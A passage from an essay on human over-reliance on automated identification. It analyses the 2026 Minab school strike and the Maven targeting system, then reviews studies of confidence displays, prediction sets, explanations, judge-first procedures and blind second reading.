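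The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, namely an attack directed at a civilian site. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

### The database entry and the analyst's note

The school building had once belonged to the base. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, describes satellite images from 2013 that showed the base and the school sharing a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

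An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

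According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the entry. Kaine (2026), one of the 25 senators, wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". His letter gives no source, and he may have relied on the same reports. If he is right, each revalidation made the entry look more trustworthy. But unless the reviewers looked at new images, the revalidations added no more evidence than the repeated photograph comparisons did in the Kimberlee Williams case.

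The school could be found without secret intelligence. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

### The rush for targets

Intelligence officers are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data on a target against newer imagery from a sister agency, according to The New York Times (2026). Three sources told CNN that this did not happen for many Iranian targets because Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly as the war approached. They said staff updated "high-tier" targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these were mobile and most threatening to American forces. Many low-tier entries, including the one for the school, remained out of date when the war began, and some relied on information ten years old.

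Looking for launchers first made sense because they move. But a building's use can change while its location stays the same, and its coordinates won't show the change.

Both MIDB and MARS contained warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform for developing targets contained similar alerts. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that, according to two of the sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

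O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours. Checking them all would have been a large job, but a possible one. The New York Times describes dozens or even hundreds of intelligence analysts at the military's regional commands. If 100 analysts had divided up 1,000 targets and spent an hour on each, they would have finished in ten hours. The actual workload was probably larger, because planners must have considered many targets that they did not strike on the first day, and some checks take longer than an hour. But the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

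Two other safeguards may have failed. Target vetting, an optional procedure in American doctrine, checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Albergotti's sources also described a normal review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which staff could send anything that looked odd to them to image-comparison software. A reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to do so.

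### Competing explanations

Suspicion fell on AI early. American forces had reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude to help plan the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. After the school strike, a Defense Department programmer told a local news outlet that the department had increased its use of a Claude-based system (Defense One, 2026).

Albergotti rejected this explanation in a report for Semafor on 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists. These sources said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance, and would have come from a list compiled over decades. AI was mostly useful for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this error, since it could have compared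 the images or searched the internet.

These sources spoke before the military's investigators submitted their report in April, and much of what they said described how targeting normally works. Their accounts are good evidence that the site came from an existing list, but weaker evidence about what happened after the site entered Maven.

Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, for a September investigation that EconoTimes summarises, that military records labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg connected this to staff cuts and to decisions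 that changed the team's role.

If that account is correct, Albergotti was too quick to call the early suspicion of AI wrong. Another system might have found the school on the internet, but this one apparently repeated the mistake in the record. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Semafor's, but they are also anonymous. People in a command under investigation may also prefer to put some of the blame on its software.

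Both accounts of the Minab school strike agree that people had failed to correct a wrong record. They differ over whether Maven's recommendation made anyone less likely to question the record.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also told Semafor that staff might rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review".

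*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the American military could make terrible identification errors without it. This does not rule out that Maven contributed to the 2026 strike.

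The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, and nobody has credibly reported otherwise. A person who makes the final decision can still defer to a machine, a record or a colleague.

### What the staff relied on

The school's label as a military site seems to have come from people at an intelligence agency, although a Maven recommendation to attack it as one would count as an AI identification. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy in recognising objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are of little use here, because no public account suggests that Maven identified the school as a naval building from an image.

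Whether Maven's recommendation was a reason to trust the label depends on what the system had examined:

odds that the site is military after the recommendation = odds from the record alone × (chance that Maven recommends it if it is still military ÷ chance that Maven recommends it if it has become a school)

If Maven worked only from the label, it would have been equally likely to recommend the site whether or not the site was still military. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the recommendation would add no evidence. An officer who gives an old record a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, should still give it 90% after seeing the recommendation. If she mistakes the recommendation for a fresh check that favours a military site by three to one, her odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. Her estimate of the risk of error falls by nearly two thirds, although nobody has looked at the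 building. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar error when they treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own readings.

An officer might also have given no thought to Maven and trusted the entry, or assumed that somebody else had updated it. A commander who read the warnings and went ahead may have known that some entries were probably wrong and accepted the risk to save time, which would not be deference.

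| Explanation | What the person believed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to an AI identification | Maven had assessed the site | Staff questioned old entries less often when Maven recommended them |
| Deference to a database entry | The record was correct | Staff accepted old entries equally often with and without a recommendation |
| Deference to the process | Somebody else had checked the entry | Reviewers named each other's approval as their reason |
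| Deliberate risk | The entry might be wrong, but speed mattered more | Messages in which commanders discussed the warnings and went ahead |

Different people could fit different rows. CNN's sources describe something close to deliberate risk among senior commanders, and Bloomberg's describe some staff deferring to Maven. The reports do not establish whether those staff ever saw the warnings. If the warnings were in the databases but not beside Maven's recommendation, a careful officer could have missed them. If they appeared on the same screen, an officer who approved the site disregarded a correct automated warning. General distrust of software would not have helped him, since the warning also came from software.

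The public evidence best supports deference to the old record as the explanation for the mistake about the building. Every detailed account includes it, and it requires no assumption about how Maven works. Maven's recommendation could plausibly have strengthened that deference, but the evidence for this is anonymous descriptions of what some staff thought. Even if nobody trusted Maven too much, it may have contributed by making it possible to propose more targets than people could check. According to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, and the ability to cross-check them was eroding (GZERO Media, 2026).

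Maven's logs could settle part of this if they record what the screen displayed about the site, including the age of the entry and any warning, and how long each reviewer had it open. Investigators could also compare how often staff rechecked other out-of-date entries from the same weeks, depending on whether Maven had recommended them. That comparison would be imperfect, because Maven probably recommended the more important sites. To avoid this problem, researchers could give targeting officers the same old entries, some of them wrong, and randomly present each one as a Maven recommendation or a plain record. The difference in wrong approvals between the two would be the effect of the software.

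### The unpublished inquiry

The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so they may already know what the reviewers believed. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report to the command in April. Central Command has given only a handful of officers access to the interviews, according to Cohen's sources.

They also said that military leaders had not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. Trump said in July that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

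Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The report was apparently still unpublished at the end of November. By then, more than 160 members of Congress had demanded answers about the strike, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group.

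### More AI to check the intelligence

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have already made dozens of changes to Maven, ahead of publication. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

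These changes address the old record more directly than a general reminder to distrust AI would. A program that compared the Minab entry with recent satellite images or a business directory could have found the contradiction in seconds. It would also have used evidence independent of the entry, which the original recommendation seems to have lacked.

However, staff may come to assume that Maven has cleared any target it does not flag. Radiologists at Nottingham found far fewer cancers when the software had failed to mark them, and an analyst could similarly overlook a school. The accounts of the changes do not give figures for how often the new checks miss a civilian building, so nobody outside the military can tell how large this danger is.

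Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer removes the site from one day's list, the old label remains in the database until a person changes it. An analyst noticed and recorded the problem at Minab in 2019, but the entry stayed the same for almost seven years.

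## Showing the operator how uncertain the system is

An officer could not tell from the general warnings in the databases behind the Minab strike which entries were wrong. Software could instead show the uncertainty of each identification, so that the operator spends more effort on the doubtful ones.

The argument for such a display has three premises:

1. The system's confidence tracks its errors, so identifications with low confidence are wrong more often than those with high confidence.
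2. The operator understands the display.
3. The operator acts differently because of it, and makes fewer mistakes as a result.

A display can change people's behaviour without helping them tell right identifications from wrong ones. If it makes them equally suspicious of every identification, they will reject more of both.

### Forms of display

Suppose that software classifies a vehicle in a blurred drone image as "truck" with 46% confidence, "tank" with 38%, "bus" with 12% and "tractor" with 4%. Developers could present this result in several ways.

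| Form | What the operator receives |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Truck, 46% |
| Verbal category | Possibly a truck |
| List of fixed length | Truck, tank, bus |
| Prediction set | Truck or tank, from a method that includes the right answer at least 80% of the time |
| Abstention | No identification |
| Hidden score | Truck, tank and bus in random order, without figures |

A percentage is precise but easy to misread, like the "93% match" in the Dillon case. A verbal category is quicker to take in, but two people may understand "possibly" differently. A list of fixed length offers alternatives, but it is equally long for sharp and blurred pictures, whereas a prediction set grows when the system is less certain.

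A system that abstains gives an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. The FBI search in the Robert Williams case had the same effect as an abstention because it returned no candidates. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate scheme by Babbar and colleagues, in which the system passes a case to a person if it predicts that the person will be more accurate.

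Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners want to remove the scores from candidate lists and shuffle the order, so that neither can influence the comparison. This protects the examiner's independence, but it discards the information in the ranking and doesn't show how uncertain the system is.

### Building a prediction set

Cresswell and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that turns a program's rough confidence figures into sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. An army could, for example, require the sets to include the right vehicle at least 80% of the time.

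1. Analysts collect images with known answers that the software did not see in training. This example uses nine, but a real calibration set would be much larger.
2. For each image, they subtract the software's confidence in the correct label from 1. If those confidences were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, the results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A high result means that the software had little confidence in the truth.
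3. They add one to the number of images and multiply by the success rate they want, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.80 = 8, so the eighth-lowest result, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, the set includes every label whose result is no higher than 0.70, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.30.

The blurred image therefore gets the set "truck or tank". A sharp image with 92% for "truck" would get only "truck".

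The guarantee depends on the new image being of the same sort as the other nine. The result for its correct label is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. In eight of those ten positions, the result does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct label.

The 80% guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets could miss tanks much more often than trucks. The guarantee also fails if new images differ from the calibration images. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, degraded photographs with blur, snow and frost. Sets designed to contain the right label 95% of the time then typically contained it only about 80% of the time. A police force that calibrated its software on custody photographs could expect a similar problem with stills from shop cameras.

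Face searches have a further difficulty because the culprit may not be in the gallery. The possible answers would have to include "nobody here", and the calibration searches would have to include enough cases in which that answer was correct.

### Whether confidence tracks errors

A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still not help an operator choose which cases to check. A program that is right in 84% of cases and reports 84% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same figure for its errors as for its correct answers.

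Some programs do much better than that. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues used one that judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Its confidence figures were poorly calibrated at first, so the researchers corrected them using other reviews. The program misjudged seven of the 25 test reviews on which it was least confident (28%) and one of the other 25 (4%). A second test with book reviews gave the same split.

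If this program had abstained on the 25 reviews it was least confident about, the error rate among its answers would have fallen from 16% to 4%. People would then have had to judge those 25 reviews without help. They might also have checked the remaining answers less carefully, as people tend to do with reliable automation.

Language models are less dependable in this respect. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that these models often report high confidence in wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on such answers in more than one language.

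### Whether operators understand the display

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of showing people the output of a real face recognition system. They asked 110 Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, first alone and then with the system's output. One group saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 counted as a match, and the other saw only whether the system counted the pair as a match.

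Both groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "same" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. People seem to have learned something useful from the score about how close a case was. However, the system made no mistakes on these pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether a score helps people catch a false match.

Words are harder to standardise than numbers. Language models and people differ in what they mean by phrases such as "very likely", according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). Wording also affects how people respond. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

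A radiologist who receives the prediction set "benign or cancer" knows that the software has ruled out neither, but not which is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a set is not fully defined. Participants in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues seemed to grasp the stated success rate. When told that 94% of the sets contained the right answer, they chose an answer from the set 95% of the time. That is close to the average, but it does not show that they knew which sets to distrust.

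### Whether the display improves decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested a well-calibrated display on 72 online workers, who predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, first alone and then with the option of using a program's answer. Half also saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so doubtful cases were common.

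When the program's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the confidence figure used the program's answer more often than those who did not. At lower levels the figure made little difference. Participants therefore responded to the figure roughly as its designers would want, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest a reason. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the program, and they were less accurate than the program even in its low-confidence cases, so when they distrusted it, they had nothing better to rely on. In the high-confidence cases, most of them had already agreed with it.

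A warning that an identification is doubtful helps only if the operator has better judgement than the software in that case or can get more evidence. Better judgement may be rare, because people and software often struggle with the same cases. Cresswell and colleagues found this with names in sentences, and Mueller and colleagues note that it also happens with faces.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged 15 synthetic breast imaging cases, some with a risk estimate that fitted the case and some with one that did not. Their median confidence was 4 in the estimates that fitted and 2 in those that didn't, so many residents noticed that something was wrong. Even so, the share of correct recommendations about what to do next fell from 84.0% with fitting estimates to 67.3% with the others. Advanced residents hardly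 changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The totals imply that the other residents fell from about 77% to 45%.

Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step in the reasoning, or highlighting on the words the model had been less likely to produce. Everyone could open links or search the web for more evidence.

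Participants without an uncertainty display were right 65.7% of the time, and those with one were right between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time, depending on the display. These differences could be due to chance. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often overall (73% compared with 67%). Figures for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check, and they opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display. They seem to have used the figures as a substitute for some of the checking that the figures should have encouraged.

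This may have been a harsh test. The researchers balanced the questions for both correctness and uncertainty, so the model's confidence may have been about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If so, nobody could have used that confidence to tell which answers were right.

Other recent work suggests that a person's confidence is a poor measure of whether a display helps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI was certain than when it was uncertain, but only 0.14 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a chart of forecast uncertainty lowered participants' confidence, but confidence was not clearly related to how well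 they did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

Some results also favour confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which such scores improved diagnosis, though it found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

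Prediction sets have stronger experimental support. Cresswell and colleagues assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object after seeing it for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third had no help, a third always saw the program's top three answers, and a third saw prediction sets. The researchers made both displays contain the right answer about equally often. People did better with prediction sets on all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three answers.

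The benefit was largest when the set contained a single label. In those cases the display ruled out the other two labels, which helped people accept a right answer but did not help them catch a wrong one. The program's first choice was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, so participants would have done better by copying it. They also learned the correct answer after each case, which a detective seldom does.

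Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that the value of a prediction set depended on how hard the image was. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. On easy photographs that the researchers had degraded, people were right 89.6% of the time with the software's top label, 85.7% with its top ten and 79.5% with a prediction set. On hard degraded photographs, people did best with prediction sets, even though these averaged between 30 and 91 labels. The software's top choices were usually wrong on these photographs, but a long set still included the right label. The comparison is imperfect because only the other two displays included percentages.

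### Explanations

Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer, hoping that users who see faulty reasoning will realize the answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people, who judged beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law-school admission test. Those who had AI help all saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

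On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the program was right 84% of the time. People who saw the program's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, or 88% when the program also explained its answer. Nobody saw the answer without the confidence figure, so the experiment cannot show how much the figure contributed.

Explanations hardly changed average accuracy because, on the beer reviews and the test questions, they helped people when the program was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did better with an explanation even when the program was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for the program's second-best answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the low-confidence answers but did not become more accurate.

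Physicians responded to explanations in a similar way. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and the others saw a typical image of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could be due to chance. Boxes made physicians quicker to adopt the advice whether or not it was right. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how either kind compares with none.

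A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations improved performance in five of thirteen studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Radiologists in Milan followed fewer wrong recommendations when they had heatmaps, though practice may account for part of that result.

Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations made people more confident while their accuracy stayed at about 49%, compared with about 76% for the AI. By contrast, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that physicians benefited from seeing GPT-4's reasoning step by step. But GPT-4 was right more often in that format (80%) than when it gave a standard answer (75%), so better answers may explain some of the benefit.

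### Confident errors

If the system is wrong but highly confident, the operator sees a high percentage or a single label, just as when the system is right. The display therefore helps least with these errors, which are also the ones people are most likely to accept, because a high figure makes them readier to follow the software.

Prediction sets have the same weakness. When Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tested their sets on 25,000 ordinary photographs, 13,967 sets contained at most one label. About 545 of these lacked the right label. They made up more than half of all the sets that missed it, and almost nothing about them would have looked doubtful.

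Face searches make this problem worse because they select candidates for their high scores. At Minab, a confidence figure probably would not have helped if Maven had calculated it from the old database entry.

Supporters of these displays can reply that no safeguard catches everything, and that a calibrated figure still directs attention to cases where errors are common. In the test with beer reviews, someone with time to check only half of the answers could have found seven of the eight errors by starting with those that had the lowest confidence scores. A random half would have contained four on average.

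This gain has to outweigh any loss of attention to the confident cases:

change in errors caught = (errors in doubtful cases × rise in the share caught) − (errors in confident cases × fall in the share caught)

Suppose operators catch 40% of all errors without a display. With one, they catch 60% of the errors in doubtful cases but only 10% of those in confident cases. If seven of eight errors are in doubtful cases, as with the beer reviews, operators catch about one more error with the display than without it. If only three of the eight are, operators catch about one fewer. At these invented rates, the display helps operators catch more errors only if more than 60% of the errors are in doubtful cases.

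Showing uncertainty also helps more when the operator can act usefully on a doubtful case. In breast screening, a radiologist can often ask a colleague or recall the woman for another test. The German study in which software referred its uncertain mammograms to radiologists found such a gain.

A police force with other leads could drop low-scoring face matches and lose little, and an army could hold back doubtful targets until analysts had looked at new images. But even when the score is high, a detective should still check an alibi, and an army officer should still find out what a building is used for now.

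## Steps that make the operator judge first

Operators can ignore a confidence figure. An organisation can go further by adding procedural friction, a required step that delays action on the software's output or makes it conditional, for example on a written answer or a colleague's agreement.

Some steps change the operator's judgement. For example, a detective who lists the culprit's features before seeing the AI's candidate has something to compare the candidate with. Other steps, such as ticking a box beside "I have compared the photographs", only take time. To tell which kind a step is, researchers have to count how many wrong outputs and how many right outputs people reject, with and without the step.

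### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff go through checklists, pause before a diagnosis or name an alternative to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

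| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice after a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The steps reduced the harm from wrong advice but didn't remove it, since people working alone did much better on the meals where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the steps also lowered accuracy on the meals where the advice was right, from about 72% to about 67%.

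The three steps did not differ significantly, so committing to an answer may not be essential. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to wait formed a guess while waiting and then checked the advice against it.

The paper also reports that people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence is a correlation: workers who liked or trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. Average liking was 3.62 out of 5 with the forcing steps and 3.78 without them, a difference that could be chance. Workers did find the forcing designs more complex.

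The benefit also varied between workers. When the AI was wrong, workers who enjoy demanding mental work chose the best substitute for the right ingredient 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For the other workers, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

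Professionals may respond differently from online workers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

The radiologists who saw the AI immediately agreed with 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. But the second group hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about one in twenty of those on which they and the AI disagreed. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the first group to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first had protected them from the AI's influence, but they seem to have become attached to their initial answers.

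On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and in this experiment it was wrong about 6% of the time. The group was small and the estimates are rough. Judging first did not take noticeably longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

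Doctors who judge first still sometimes change their minds after seeing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer 17 times (about 35%). This is close to the rate at which radiologists in Milan abandoned correct readings they had made before seeing the AI.

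In 15 of the 17 cases, the physician thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer. When no source seemed to support it, physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25. Having to rate the sources may have made them take the model more seriously than the veterinary radiologists took theirs. Every physician answered before seeing the model's answer, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have followed the model if they had seen its answer first.

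*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting the AI first with answering first, in a randomised trial of 70 American doctors who worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did about nine percentage points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so these doctors generally gained by following it.

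In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The researchers had instructed the program to analyse the case independently, but they saw unexpected signs that the doctors' answers influenced it. An AI that has read the doctor's answer cannot give a fully independent second opinion, and the doctor may take its agreement as confirmation.

The best order may also depend on how much time people have. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Qin and colleagues found that early access to a language model helped people think critically under time pressure but could make them worse at it when they had enough time.

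In real clinics, people can see the software's assessment before they make their own. In the German screening study, radiologists could see the software's "normal" tags in the worklist before they opened an examination. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. A radiologist who opened an untagged examination therefore already knew that the AI had not tagged it as normal.

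### Revealing the evidence in a fixed order

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what is there before seeing anything from the suspect. An expanded version also covers other case information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should see only what is relevant to their task, beginning with the most objective and least biasing material. For example, a handwriting expert would study the questioned document before the suspect's writing.

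The method guards against circular reasoning like that of the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order at least partly because the Inspector General had criticized those examiners.

Other information can sway examiners too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced people's decisions. These studies are good evidence of the problem, but they do not measure how many errors a fixed order prevents.

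Some examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply, a mathematical model of the process. If irrelevant information leads an examiner to declare a match on a weaker resemblance, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Context still matters to the case as a whole. In the Dillon case, the restaurant manager's remark that the suspect was a regular was relevant to the detective's assessment of the evidence but not to the comparison of the faces.

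A police force could adopt the method easily. Before opening the search result, the detective would list the visible features of the person in the still, such as moles, scars, ear shape and approximate height, and mark which ones the image is too poor to show. He would then compare the candidate with that list. If the still was too blurred to list any features, he would find this out before a name and a percentage made it seem clearer.

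### Written reasons and waiting periods

Requiring operators to write down the reason for a decision can make them notice when they don't have one. But if they must explain a rejection and can accept with one click, the requirement encourages them to accept the software's output. In the experiment on suggested annotations, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A rule meant to reduce deference should therefore make accepting an output at least as much work as rejecting it.

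The form of the reason also matters. Detectives in the Kimberlee Williams case wrote that they had "confirmed" her as the culprit or that her photographs "matched". These words record a conclusion and could go into any application. If detectives were asked to name the three clearest differences between the faces and explain each one, their answers would be harder to reuse.

A waiting period requires no writing. It helped in the meal experiment, where people had to wait before seeing the advice. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises other work in which well-designed delays helped people tell right advice from wrong. People skimmed when there was too little friction, and too much burdened them needlessly.

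Delays have been less successful when people search for something rare. People, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss far more targets when targets seldom appear. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this effect remained when people had to wait before answering, and when they were shown which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. An operator can use a wait before the AI's answer to form a view. If the wait comes afterwards, he may only spend longer looking at a picture he has already dismissed.

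### Second readers who cannot see the first answer

A second reader can catch the first reader's mistake, but may also copy it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using the records of 1.1 million women screened in ordinary practice in England. For about a third of the women, the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second. Disagreements went to a third reader or a group.

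When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. If seeing the decision caused the whole difference, it prevented about 2,200 disagreements. When the first reader had cleared a woman, hiding the decision barely changed how often the second reader recalled her.

When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, the programme recalled 3.96% of women instead of 4.16% and found about the same share of cancers. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible. Some of this reflects differences between screening centres, since the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reading was blind, and a later reader could not have influenced them. But recall was also lower with blind reading at the six centres that used both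 methods.

In a Dutch programme where no third reader settled disagreements, blind double reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues note that blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

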